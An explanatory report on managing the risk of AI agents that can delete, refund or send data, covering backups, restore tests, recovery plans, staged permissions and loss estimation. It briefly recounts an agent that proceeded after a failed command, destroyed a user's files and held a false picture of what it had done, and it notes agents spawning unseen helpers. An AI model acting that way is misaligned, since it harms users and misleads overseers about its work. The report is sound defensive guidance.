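Maturity Level One of the Essential Eight requires only that ordinary accounts be unable to change or delete backups. Level Two extends this to privileged accounts, except those of backup administrators. The shop's agent can reach the hosting account that holds the backups, so its login is probably privileged, and Level One controls might not stop it from changing or deleting them. Level Two controls would, unless the login also has a backup administrator's rights.

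Cloud companies sell storage of this kind. According to Microsoft's *Protect backups from ransomware FAQ*, its backups sit in a vault that applications can't access directly. People with management rights can still change the vault's settings, so Microsoft advises limiting those rights. The vault would not protect backups from an agent that holds an administrator's login.

Staff must be able to reach the backups even if the agent has deleted their accounts. The NCSC suggests a separate account, or a passphrase that the customer stores on paper and gives to the backup company by phone. If the backups are encrypted, the shop also needs a spare copy of the key, because deleting the only one would make every backup useless.

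#### Copies that nobody can change

Nobody can store every backup forever, so the NCSC recommends deciding in advance how long to keep each one. For example, it suggests keeping daily copies for a month and monthly copies for a year.

That schedule wouldn't suit the shop. If the agent deleted three live orders a night for two months, as in its slower worst-case scenario, the daily copies would cover only the second month. Orders stay open for about five days, so most of the 90 deleted in the first month would have been placed and deleted between monthly copies. The shop should instead keep the copy it makes before each clean-up for 90 days.

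It should also set the limit in days rather than in copies. If the system keeps only the latest 30 copies, a fault that triggers 30 backups in an afternoon would replace all the good ones.

#### Delayed deletion

Soft-delete works only if someone checks before the waiting period ends. The waiting period has to be longer than the longest gap between checks plus the time needed to respond. From 6 p.m. on a Friday to 9 a.m. on the Tuesday after a long weekend is 87 hours, so seven days leaves a reasonable margin. The NCSC adds that customer accounts shouldn't be able to erase data during the waiting period, and that an alert should reach the owner even if the main systems are down.

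The shop could go further and never let the agent delete anything. The agent would only mark an order as deleted, which hides it from staff. A fixed script with its own login would erase the marked orders a week later. Until then, staff could undo a mistake by removing the mark. The shop would also have to stop its mail system from sending a cancellation notice when an order is marked.

#### A timed restore test

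NIST advises organisations to run their first recovery tests before a system goes into operation, under conditions close to normal, and with explicit criteria for success. The shop could run its test like this:

1. Copy the order database to a spare system that can't email customers, and note the number of the latest order.
2. Delete the open orders there, then add ten new ones to represent later work.
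3. Phone the employee on duty, who restores the orders using only the written plan and the backup account.
4. Count the missing orders, open a sample to check the contents, and confirm that the ten later orders are still there.
5. Record the time from the deletion until the warehouse could have shipped an order.

The test starts with a phone call because a plan can fail if nobody answers. NIST lists notification procedures among the things to test, and warns against relying on email because the sender can't be sure anyone has read it.

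A recovery time objective (RTO) counts from when a system becomes unavailable, not from when someone notices. If the agent deletes every order at 2 a.m. and staff arrive at 9 a.m., the shop has already missed its four-hour limit. It could pay for an alert that wakes someone, but running the agent's clean-up during working hours would be cheaper.

Work can remain after the data is restored, so NIST distinguishes the RTO from the maximum tolerable downtime, the longest interruption the business as a whole can accept. If the shop restores its orders in four hours but has lost the last 17, one person needs another four and a quarter hours to re-enter them. If the shop can tolerate only eight hours of downtime, it would need a second person or a faster restore.

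### What no backup can restore

A backup can replace the shop's own data, but it has no effect on a customer's inbox, a bank's records or another company's systems. The recovery plan needs other measures for those:

| What the agent did | What to prepare before launch | What may still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sent a wrong message | A correction, and someone with authority to send it | The recipient has already acted on the message |
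| Made a wrong payment | The bank's emergency number and a budget for compensation | The recipient keeps the money |
| Disclosed a password or token | Instructions for revoking and replacing it | Someone has already used it |
| Disclosed customers' details | A list of whom to notify, with any legal deadlines | The details stay known |
| Changed another company's records | A contact there and a log of the exact change | The company can't or won't reverse it |

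NIST recommends that organisations list a contact for every outside organisation whose systems connect to theirs. This helps an agent's owner reach business partners, but agents can also affect people who have no relationship with the owner, such as the gym customer who lost a place on a waiting list.

Shi and DiFranzo found clear information about monitoring in 37 of the 63 public papers and documents they examined, but only one clearly explained how someone could challenge an agent's action. They point out that an affected person may receive no notice, no reference for the action and no way to have it corrected. The shop's notices should therefore explain what the agent changed, give a reference number and name a person who can correct it.

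Someone also has to make decisions before all the facts are known. If the mail assistant may have sent out the customer spreadsheet, warning 3,000 people right away could alarm them unnecessarily, but waiting for confirmation gives fraudsters more time. NIST advises giving one person the authority to activate a recovery plan and naming a successor. The shop could let the same person decide whether and when to warn customers, so that staff don't spend the first hour arguing about who should decide.

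### A recovery plan in seven steps

Here is a plan for the clean-up agent. The time limits are invented and count from the first alert. The limits for restoring and checking the orders leave half an hour of the four-hour RTO for someone to notice the problem.

| Step | Action | Owner | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop the agent | Halt the agent, anything it has started and its schedule | Employee on duty | 5 minutes |
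| 2. Revoke its credentials | Cancel its login and every password or token it could read | Employee on duty | 15 minutes |
| 3. Preserve the logs | Copy the logs and the database's current state to the backup account | Head of engineering | 30 minutes |
| 4. Find every affected system | Trace each tool call, including messages, payments and changes at other companies | Head of engineering | 1 hour |
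| 5. Restore or compensate | Add back the missing orders with automatic emails turned off, and contact customers | Heads of engineering and customer service | 3 hours |
| 6. Check later work | Compare the result with orders and shipments since the mistake | Warehouse manager | 3 hours 30 minutes |
| 7. Decide on restart | Approve, restrict or retire the agent | Shop's owner | 2 working days |

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommends mechanisms to interrupt or halt agents. Halting one agent may not be enough, because it can start others that operators don't always see. Revoking the agent's credentials also stops any of those that use the same login. But other software, such as the shop's payment page, may depend on a token that the agent could read. The shop should list those programs before launch, so that nobody hesitates to cancel the token or takes the shop offline by accident.

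The logs are useful only if the agent couldn't alter them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends running agents where they have no write access to logs, and the Essential Eight requires organisations at Maturity Level Two and above to protect logs from being changed or deleted.

#### Why a person should do the repair

The agent that made the mistake shouldn't repair it. Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes a user who asked Google's Gemini CLI agent to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as if it had worked and moved the files anyway, which destroyed them one by one. When the user asked it to reverse the operation, it looked for the files in the missing folder. An agent with a false picture of what it has done can't reliably undo it and may cause more damage.

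Cassidy, a security executive at the recovery-software company Rubrik, argues in *Why AI agent recoverability is vital for business resilience* that teams should be able to return to a clean state within minutes. Speed matters if the whole database is gone. But rewinding the database also erases later work, so for partial damage, such as 60 missing orders, staff should first spend an hour finding the affected records.

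NIST also recommends testing a restored system's security controls before reconnecting it. A database backup may include its list of logins, so restoring it could bring back access that staff had just revoked. The plan should also list whom to call next if a step takes longer than expected. At the shop, the owner might then decide to stop taking orders or pay the hosting company for urgent help.

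#### Deciding whether to restart

Engineers should test an agent with corrected instructions before returning it to full use. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes rules for agents that modify themselves, and two of them also suit repairs by people. Testers should try the changed agent on new cases that nobody used to make the change, then run it on a small scale. If engineers rewrite the clean-up instructions after studying one bad night, success on that night's orders is little evidence that the agent will handle other orders correctly. Lonkar's proposal has not been tested on a real agent, but testing on new cases is standard in statistics.

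### Recording proof in the register

"Backup tested" is too vague for the register. The shop should record the measured results next to the limits, as in this invented example:

| Detail | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 12 October 2026 | 19 October 2026 |
| Recovery time (limit: 4 hours) | 5 hours 10 minutes | 3 hours 5 minutes |
| Data lost (limit: 1 hour) | 40 minutes, or 11 orders | 35 minutes, or 10 orders |
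| Later orders kept | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Cause of any failure | Only the head of engineering had the passphrase for the backup account, and she was travelling | None |
| Write access | Blocked | Allowed until 17 January 2027 |

The backup itself was fine in the first test, so a simple check that the copy existed would have passed. The second result may be slightly too favorable if the same employee repeated the work a week later, so the next test should involve someone else.

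The agent cannot launch if the test fails or any later order is lost. The shop should also withdraw the agent's write access when the last successful test is more than 90 days old, or when someone has changed the database, the backups or the agent's permissions since then. NIST's sample policy also recommends testing after system changes, but it requires a test only once a year, which is not often enough for an agent that deletes records every night.

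People forget such rules, so the shop should enforce them through the login. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends credentials that expire when a job is complete. The shop's software could issue a new credential each night only if the register contains a valid test result, so the agent couldn't delete anything if nobody had run the test.

### Small teams and staged launch

A company with three employees may struggle to maintain separate storage, run quarterly tests and find five people to own the steps of a recovery plan. One person can own several steps, and NIST requires less for less important systems. For those, it accepts a discussion of an imaginary emergency and doesn't require a test of the backups. But the requirements depend on how much an outage would matter. The shop can't ship anything without its orders, so its database is important however few people work there.

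A better way to reduce the burden is to give the agent less power. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends increasing an agent's access in phases, and reducing it again after failures. For the clean-up agent, the stages might be:

| Stage | What the agent may do | What must exist first | When to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read only | List the test orders that it would delete | A login that can't change data, and no way to send data out | 30 nights without a live order on the list |
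| Limited changes | Mark up to 20 orders a night as deleted | The seven-day delay, a daily check and a rehearsal of removing the marks | Another 60 nights without a mistake |
| Deletion | Delete orders, up to a fixed number a night | All five conditions and the full recovery plan | Never without a limit |

In the read-only stage, staff still delete the test orders themselves. This saves little work, but it reveals the agent's mistakes before they do damage. An agent with read-only access can still leak customers' details if it can read them and contact outsiders.

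In the second stage, the agent can hide at most 20 orders a night, instead of all 2,000. If it hid live orders, staff could remove the marks in the morning. Even if they had to re-enter all 20 by hand, it would cost $400. The database has to enforce the limit, since an agent that has misunderstood its task may also miscount. Many small teams could stay at this stage permanently, because direct deletion would save them almost nothing more.

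A team may still be unable to meet one condition, for example because its hosting company doesn't offer copies that nobody can change. For the Essential Eight, the Australian Signals Directorate (2025) allows exceptions if an organisation keeps them small, documents and approves them, and reviews them regularly. It also suggests other safeguards to make up for the gap. The team could copy its orders to an external drive every day and then unplug it. Someone would have to remember to do this, so the register should name that person and give the date of the next review.

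## Estimating likelihood, impact and the cost of repair

Separate backups, restore tests and approval gates take money or time, so a company has to decide which are worth it for each agent. That depends on how likely an accident is, how much harm it would do and what the repair would cost. Many organisations rate likelihood and impact on a scale from 1 to 5. Others estimate them as probabilities and dollars, which takes longer but lets them compare a possible loss with the price of preventing it.

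### Scores from 1 to 5

After scoring a risk for likelihood and impact, as in the ARC framework, a team can multiply the two scores or look them up in a risk matrix. The matrix is a grid with likelihood along one side and impact along the other, and each cell contains a rating such as low, medium or high. A team can do this in an hour without any data, and everyone in the room can follow it.

But scores can put risks in the wrong order. Suppose a company gives likelihood a 2 if the yearly probability is between 1% and 10%, and a 3 if it is between 10% and 50%. Any loss between $10,000 and $100,000 gets a 3 for impact. Two invented risks then come out like this:

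| Risk | Yearly probability | Loss | Scores | Product | Average loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes a customer database | 9% | $90,000 | 2 and 3 | 6 | $8,100 |
| An agent sends out wrong invoices | 12% | $11,000 | 3 and 3 | 9 | $1,320 |

The invoices rank higher, although the deletion costs about six times as much in an average year. This is because their likelihoods (12% for the invoices and 9% for the deletion) fall in different bands, while their costs ($11,000 and $90,000) fall in the same one.

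Such errors are hard to avoid, as Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). A typical matrix may correctly compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, because very different risks often get the same rating. Two people may also rate the same pair in opposite ways, since judging an uncertain consequence is subjective. Cox adds that the ratings aren't enough to decide how to divide a budget, because they leave out what each precaution costs and how much it would help.

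Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, retells one of Cox's examples, which uses a matrix from a US military standard. One leak releases an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another releases ten pounds once a week. Both would arguably count as frequent. The small leak would probably get the lowest severity, for a medium risk overall, while the large one would be a high risk. But the small leak releases 52.5 pounds a week, over five times as much as the large one. Agents can cause the same problem by repeating small mistakes. An agent that undercharges 300 customers a week by $2 each costs its owner $31,200 a year, but a team that scores each mistake separately would give it the lowest impact.

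Cox's most serious criticism concerns hazards that become rarer as they become more severe. This is common, because organisations work hardest to prevent the worst accidents. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, explain the argument with a matrix of only four cells and this rule:

frequency = z − severity

Suppose each hazard's frequency and severity add up to 0.75, and the matrix counts any value above 0.5 as high. A hazard with a severity of 0.4 has a frequency of 0.35, so the matrix rates it as a low risk. A hazard with a severity of 0.7 has a frequency of only 0.05, but the matrix rates it as a medium risk because its severity is high. Multiplying frequency by severity gives 0.14 for the "low" risk and 0.035 for the "medium" one, so the matrix ranks them in the wrong order. If most hazards follow this pattern, a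 team would rank them better by guessing at random than by using the matrix.

Vatanpour and colleagues then looked for the problem in data on 12 infections that patients could catch from donated blood in Canada. The more severe infections were indeed rarer. The matrix still correctly ranked the medium risks above the low ones, although the low risks differed from each other by a factor of up to 1,000. It ranked risks wrongly only after the researchers added made-up infections that followed the same trend. They conclude that a matrix should inform decisions but not determine them.

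Scores in an agent's risk register are useful for choosing which risks to estimate in money. A team with 40 rows can use them to pick ten, as long as it also estimates every row with the highest impact score.

### Estimates in money

Wang, Neil and Fenton describe Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) as one of the most popular models for quantifying cyber security risks. The FAIR Institute's *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025) defines risk as the "probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss".

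An analyst can estimate how often a loss will occur by multiplying how often something threatens to cause it by the share of those threats that succeed. The method covers accidents, including an agent's mistakes, as well as attacks. If an agent tries to delete live records once in ten years, and the database fails to block one attempt in five, the yearly probability of a deletion is 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%.

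The magnitude includes direct losses, such as lost working time, and secondary losses from other people's reactions, such as a lawsuit. Secondary losses don't always occur, so they have their own probability. If one deletion in four leads to $40,000 of legal claims, the claims add $10,000 to the average loss per deletion.

FAIR recommends accounting for uncertainty, for example by using a range instead of a single number. According to TechTarget, analysts can ask experts for these ranges. A Monte Carlo simulation then picks a value from each range at random, calculates the loss and repeats this thousands of times. The result might be an estimated 50% chance of losing more than $100,000 in the next year.

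A simulation of losses can be badly wrong if it treats its input ranges as independent. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) estimates an agent's expected harm from the probability of a harmful action, its severity and how much the action can reach. An attacker can increase all three at once by provoking harmful actions, hiding the evidence and widening the agent's access. In the paper's simulation of a customer service agent, multiplying the three averages gave a loss of $838 per session, but the true average was $1,775. One session in 1,000 cost more than $373,000.

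Nagaraj and Lee call their paper preliminary and their figures illustrative, but the warning also applies to ordinary accidents. If an agent deletes a database on a holiday, staff will take longer both to notice and to repair the damage, so an analyst who assumes a slow response shouldn't also assume a quick repair.

### The danger of false precision

A loss estimated in dollars can look more certain than it is. In Risk.net's *Modelling cyber risk*, Rohan Amin, chief information security officer at JP Morgan, calls modelling the loss from a cyber event "at best, a guess".

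There is even less experience with AI agents. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) uses records of cyber, software and AI incidents to judge how large agents' losses could be, but treats none of them as direct evidence of how often agents cause insurance claims. The survey rates for whole organisations don't measure that frequency either.

Testing doesn't help much with rare disasters. For an agent that runs every night, a 2% chance of disaster per year means about one disaster in 18,000 nights. Thirty test nights without a disaster are still consistent with a risk of almost 10% a night. To show with 95% confidence that the risk is no higher than 2% a year, the agent would have to run for almost 150 years without a disaster.

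A more elaborate formula can make false precision worse. In *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026) multiply five factors, including a threat's frequency and severity, and divide by the effectiveness of the controls. For a warehouse robot, the residual risk comes to 2,563,283. They say the score isn't in dollars or any physical unit and is only for comparisons, but a seven-digit score looks more precise than its assumed inputs can support.

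These are good reasons to round the figures and show ranges, but not to go back to scores. A likelihood score of 2 is a guess too, and unless the scale defines its bands, nobody can compare it with what happens later. A decision may also need less precision than the critics assume. A firm considering a backup only has to judge whether the probability is high enough for the backup to pay for itself.

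### Formulas for a register

Three formulas are enough for most rows:

expected annual loss = yearly probability × loss

loss = repair labour + downtime + compensation + unrecoverable value

exposure = actions per hour × hours to detection × damage per action

The "exposure" column in the NIST template corresponds to the expected annual loss in this report. In the formula above, "exposure" instead means the damage a repeated mistake can do before someone stops it.

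FAIR sorts losses into six forms, which help to check that nothing is missing from the loss formula:

| Part of the loss | What to include | Closest forms of loss in FAIR |
|---|---|---|
| Repair labour | Hours spent on investigation, restoring and re-entry, at their full hourly cost | Response costs, replacement costs |
| Downtime | Income lost for each hour without the system | Productivity loss |
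| Compensation | Refunds, credits, fines and legal settlements | Fines and judgments |
| Unrecoverable value | Data that nobody can rebuild, and customers who leave for good | Reputation damage, loss of competitive advantage |

A team should count salaried employees' time, because they could have done other work. But if the hourly figure for downtime already includes the wages of idle staff, the same hours shouldn't appear again under repair labour.

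### An agent that could delete every booking

A hypothetical firm takes bookings for 300 holiday cottages. It wants one agent to tidy its booking database, another to issue refunds and a third to answer guests' emails. All the figures given for it below are assumptions.

The database agent could delete every booking, and the firm has no usable backup. Staff would have to rebuild the records from emails and payment receipts, which would take 3,000 hours at $60 an hour. The firm would also lose $2,000 an hour for the 48 hours before it could take new bookings, and the rebuilding would continue long after that.

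For $3,000 a year, the firm could keep a separate hourly backup that the agent can't reach. Staff would then need 20 hours to re-enter the newest bookings, and downtime would be four hours.

| | No usable backup | Separate hourly backup |
|---|---|---|
| Repair labour | 3,000 hours × $60 = $180,000 | 20 hours × $60 = $1,200 |
| Downtime | 48 hours × $2,000 = $96,000 | 4 hours × $2,000 = $8,000 |
| Loss | $276,000 | $9,200 |
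| Expected annual loss at 2% a year | $5,520 | $184 |
| Expected annual loss at 1% a year | $2,760 | $92 |

At 2% a year, the backup reduces the expected loss by $5,336, which is well above its price. At 1% it saves only $2,668, or $332 less than it costs. The firm can find the break-even probability by dividing the price of the backup by the amount it takes off the loss:

$3,000 ÷ ($276,000 − $9,200) ≈ 1.1%

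Nobody at the firm can tell a 1% risk from a 2% risk, so the firm should first check what the calculation leaves out. The table omits compensation and lost customers. If these added $33,200 to the loss without a backup, or about $111 per cottage, the backup would pay for itself even at a 1% risk. The backup would also help after a fire, a ransomware attack or an employee's mistake, so the probability should cover every way of losing the database. But if the backup works only nine times out of ten, the break-even probability rises to about 1.25%.

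In 2002 Gordon and Loeb found that, under broad assumptions, a company should never spend more than about 37% of the expected loss on protection. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this limit to controls for agents. The limit seems to rule out the backup even at 2%, because the expected loss is then $5,520, which allows spending of about $2,030, and the backup costs $3,000.

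However, Gordon and Loeb's result concerns spending that lowers the probability of a breach, with diminishing returns. A backup reduces the damage, not the probability, and the firm must buy a whole one or none. Comparing the backup's cost with the savings is therefore a better guide. The 37% limit makes more sense for controls that a firm can buy in any amount, such as hours of human review.

### When expected loss and the worst case disagree

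Suppose the firm settles on a 1% probability after all and finds no other costs. If it decides by expected loss, it won't buy the backup. Under a worst-case rule, it limits any single plausible loss, whatever the probability. If the firm has $150,000 in the bank, it might not survive a $276,000 loss, so under this rule it has to buy the backup or keep the agent out of the database.

#### The case for expected loss

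Expected loss works well for an organisation that can spread its risks. A large company with 100 such databases, each with a 1% risk, would lose about one a year on average. Backing up all of them would cost $300,000 a year and save $266,800, so the company would do slightly better by paying for the repairs. Estimating probabilities also keeps a firm from spending its whole budget on rare disasters. Without those estimates, it would have no reason to spend less on preventing a one-in-a-million accident than a one-in-fifty accident with the same loss.

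But the large company's reasoning assumes that its databases fail separately. If the same agent manages all 100, one faulty update could destroy many of them at once. In a simulation by Nagaraj and Lee, a fleet of 256 independent agents needed reserves of $153 per agent to cover severe but recoverable losses. When all the agents shared one underlying model, the fleet needed $782 per agent.

#### The case for a worst-case rule

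A small firm may not survive long enough to benefit from a favorable average outcome. At an annual risk of 1%, the firm has an almost 10% chance of losing the database at least once in ten years. In the expected-loss calculation, this risk is equivalent to a yearly bill of $2,760, which the firm could easily pay.

Similarly, on Vatanpour and colleagues' scales for blood infections, HIV was 10,000 times as severe as hepatitis G but 10,000 times as rare. Multiplying frequency by severity therefore gave both the same score, though a blood bank could still reasonably give HIV priority.

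Nagaraj and Lee combine both approaches. They let an organisation trade ordinary losses against the cost of controls, but require the probability of an irreversible catastrophe to stay below a fixed limit. In their simulation, with a limit of one in 1,000, reviewing more actions beforehand helped to meet the limit, but better recovery made no difference. They assumed that catastrophes couldn't be reversed, so this result illustrates their argument but isn't evidence for it.

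A worst-case rule sets no limit on spending for safety, but a firm never has to spend more on precautions than the agent is worth, because it can always decide not to use the agent. If the agent saves $10,000 a year and the precautions cost $15,000, staff should keep doing the work by hand.

The two rules disagree less if the firm counts its own closure as a cost. Suppose closing would also cost the owner $100,000 in future income. The loss without a backup is then $376,000, and at a 1% probability the backup saves $3,668 a year, so both rules favour it. The worst-case rule is still useful because it doesn't depend on the probability, which is the least reliable number in the calculation.

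The booking firm should buy the backup. Even if its figures are right, it would pay an average of $332 a year to remove a loss that could close it. A small firm would be sensible to deal first with any plausible loss it couldn't survive, then use expected loss for the rest. ARC's double threshold, by contrast, can drop a loss the firm couldn't survive from the list because its likelihood is low.

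### Wrong refunds

The refund agent might misread a new cancellation policy and send $50 to guests who aren't entitled to it. If it makes 100 wrong refunds an hour and nobody notices for six hours, the exposure is 100 × 6 × $50, or $30,000. The firm can limit the number of refunds per hour, shorten the time to detection, or do both:

| | Staff notice after 6 hours | Staff notice within 1 hour |
|---|---|---|
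| 100 refunds an hour | $30,000 | $5,000 |
| No more than 20 refunds an hour | $6,000 | $1,000 |

Some guests might return the money, but the firm can't count on that. If it guesses that the mistake has a 10% chance of happening in a year, the two measures together reduce the expected annual loss from $3,000 to $100. Setting them up might take an engineer eight hours and cost $480, which is less than the expected saving in the first year.

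The limit has to be high enough for normal work. If the firm usually makes eight refunds an hour, a limit of 20 leaves some room, but a storm could lead to hundreds of legitimate cancellations. A manager, but not the agent, should be able to raise the limit for a day.

An hourly limit also misses slow mistakes. If the agent makes ten wrong refunds an hour for 60 hours over a long weekend, it never reaches the limit but still gives away $30,000. The firm therefore also needs a daily limit that stops the agent until a person has looked at the refunds.

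Chen (2026) proposes a more elaborate system in *Insuring Every Action*. Software estimates the possible loss from each risky action and subtracts it from a fixed budget. When too little of the budget is left, the software replaces the action with a safer one, such as a draft refund for a person to approve. But refunds below a set amount don't use any of the budget. This rule alone could let through all 600 wrong $50 refunds, so a simple count of refunds is still necessary.

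The firm also has to check that the payment system enforces the limit. *Bounded Loops (2026)* describes a defect in the researchers' own software for running agents. Everything an operator could inspect looked correct despite the defect. The firm should attempt 21 refunds within an hour in a test system and confirm that the last one fails.

### A leaked guest list

The mail agent can read a file with the names, addresses and travel dates of 20,000 guests, and it can email anyone. If it sends the file to an outsider, nobody can make the information secret again.

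The firm can estimate some of the cost. Notifying the guests might cost $40,000 at $2 each, with another $15,000 for legal advice and $6,000 for 100 hours of staff time, for a total of at least $61,000. The rest depends on who reads the file and what they do with it. A burglar could use it to find out which homes will be empty and when, and guests might sue. *Modelling cyber risk* describes compensation to customers and lost future business as difficult, if not impossible, to quantify accurately.

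The owners of a limited company normally can't lose more than they have invested, but that doesn't limit the harm to guests. If a register counted only the owners' losses, a leak would look cheaper the less money the firm had.

Chen reaches a similar conclusion about commitments to third parties and says that undoing them alone "cannot be priced at any budget". The firm should therefore write "at least $61,000, no sound upper bound" instead of making up a maximum. Without an upper bound, it can't calculate an expected loss, so it should focus on preventing the leak. It could remove the agent's access to the guest file and limit the agent to writing drafts. If an employee spends half an hour a day checking and sending them, this costs $7,500 over 250 working days. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much time the agent saves.

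### The finished register

*The AI Risk Register* recommends naming one person who owns each risk, one team that operates the agent and one executive who confirms the row is up to date. In a small firm, one person may fill several of these roles. At the booking firm, the director approves every row, and the register would name the owners below.

| | Deleted bookings | Wrong refunds | Leaked guest list |
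|---|---|---|---|
| Worst plausible outcome | The agent deletes every booking | The agent makes 600 wrong refunds before anyone notices | The agent sends 20,000 guests' details to an outsider |
| Can anyone undo it? | Compensable with a separate backup, otherwise hard to recover | Hard to recover, because each guest has to return the money | No |
| Needed before launch | A separate hourly backup and a restore test within four hours | Hourly and daily limits, and an alert that staff answer within an hour | No access to the guest file, and no right to send mail |
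| Loss without these measures | $276,000 | $30,000 | At least $61,000, no sound upper bound |
| Loss with these measures | $9,200 | $1,000 | The agent can't send the file, but an employee could still send a draft with a guest's details |
| Yearly probability (a guess) | 1% to 2% | 10% | Unknown |
| Expected annual loss without and with the measures | $2,760 to $5,520 without, $92 to $184 with | $3,000 without, $100 with | Not calculated |
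| Prevention cost | $3,000 a year | $480 once | $7,500 a year |
| Owner | Head of technology | Head of finance | Head of guest services |
| Launch decision | Launch after a successful restore test | Launch after the test system has blocked the 21st refund | Launch for drafts only |
| Next review | Monthly | Monthly | Monthly, and before any change to the agent's access |

*The AI Risk Register* recommends monthly reviews for agents that can change data. The mail agent can't do that on its own, but a monthly review would show whether someone had restored its permission to send mail.

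The $3,000 backup cost excludes staff time for restore tests. If four tests a year take five hours each, they add $1,200 and raise the break-even probability to about 1.6%. The firm should still pay for them, because without a test it doesn't know whether the loss would be $9,200 or $276,000.

### Checking the estimates

The firm should ask several people for a range before they hear each other's answers. Suppose two employees think rebuilding the bookings would take between 2,000 and 5,000 hours, while a third says 800 to 1,500. Averaging the answers would hide the reason for the difference. The third employee may know that the payment company can export most of the records, which the firm can check by requesting a sample export. If that reduces the work to 1,200 hours, the loss without a backup is $168,000 and the break-even probability is about 1.9%.

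People also tend to give ranges that are too narrow. *Measuring and Managing Information Risk*, Jack Freund and Jack Jones's book on the FAIR method, includes a check for this called the equivalent bet test. Suppose an employee says they are 90% sure that the work would take between 2,000 and 4,500 hours. A colleague asks them to choose between two imaginary bets. They could win $1,000 if the true figure is in that range, or win $1,000 if they draw a red ball from a bag in which nine of the ten balls are red. If the employee prefers the bag, they are less than 90% sure of the range and should widen it.

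Restore tests replace some guesses with measurements. If the firm's test restore takes seven hours instead of four, the loss with a backup rises from $9,200 to $15,200. The case for the backup hardly changes, but the firm has not met its own launch condition. It has to speed up the restore or decide openly that seven hours is acceptable.

Probabilities are harder to check because the accidents are rare. If the true risk is 1% a year, the firm has a 90% chance of seeing no accident in ten years, and even at 5% the chance is 60%. Ten years without an accident would therefore be weak evidence for choosing between the two estimates. Matrix ratings are no easier to verify. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) mentions a lack of objective ways to evaluate them among the problems with using them for public warnings.

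Near misses happen more often than accidents, so they are more informative. The firm's 2% estimate assumed one attempted deletion in ten years, with one attempt in five succeeding. Suppose the database blocks two attempts in the first six months. That suggests about four attempts a year, or 0.8 deletions a year at the same success rate. Two events are a small sample, and the true rate could plausibly be as low as one attempt every two years. Even that rate would mean a risk of about 10% a year, five times the original estimate. The firm should suspend the agent's access until someone has found the cause, and then correct the probability in the register.
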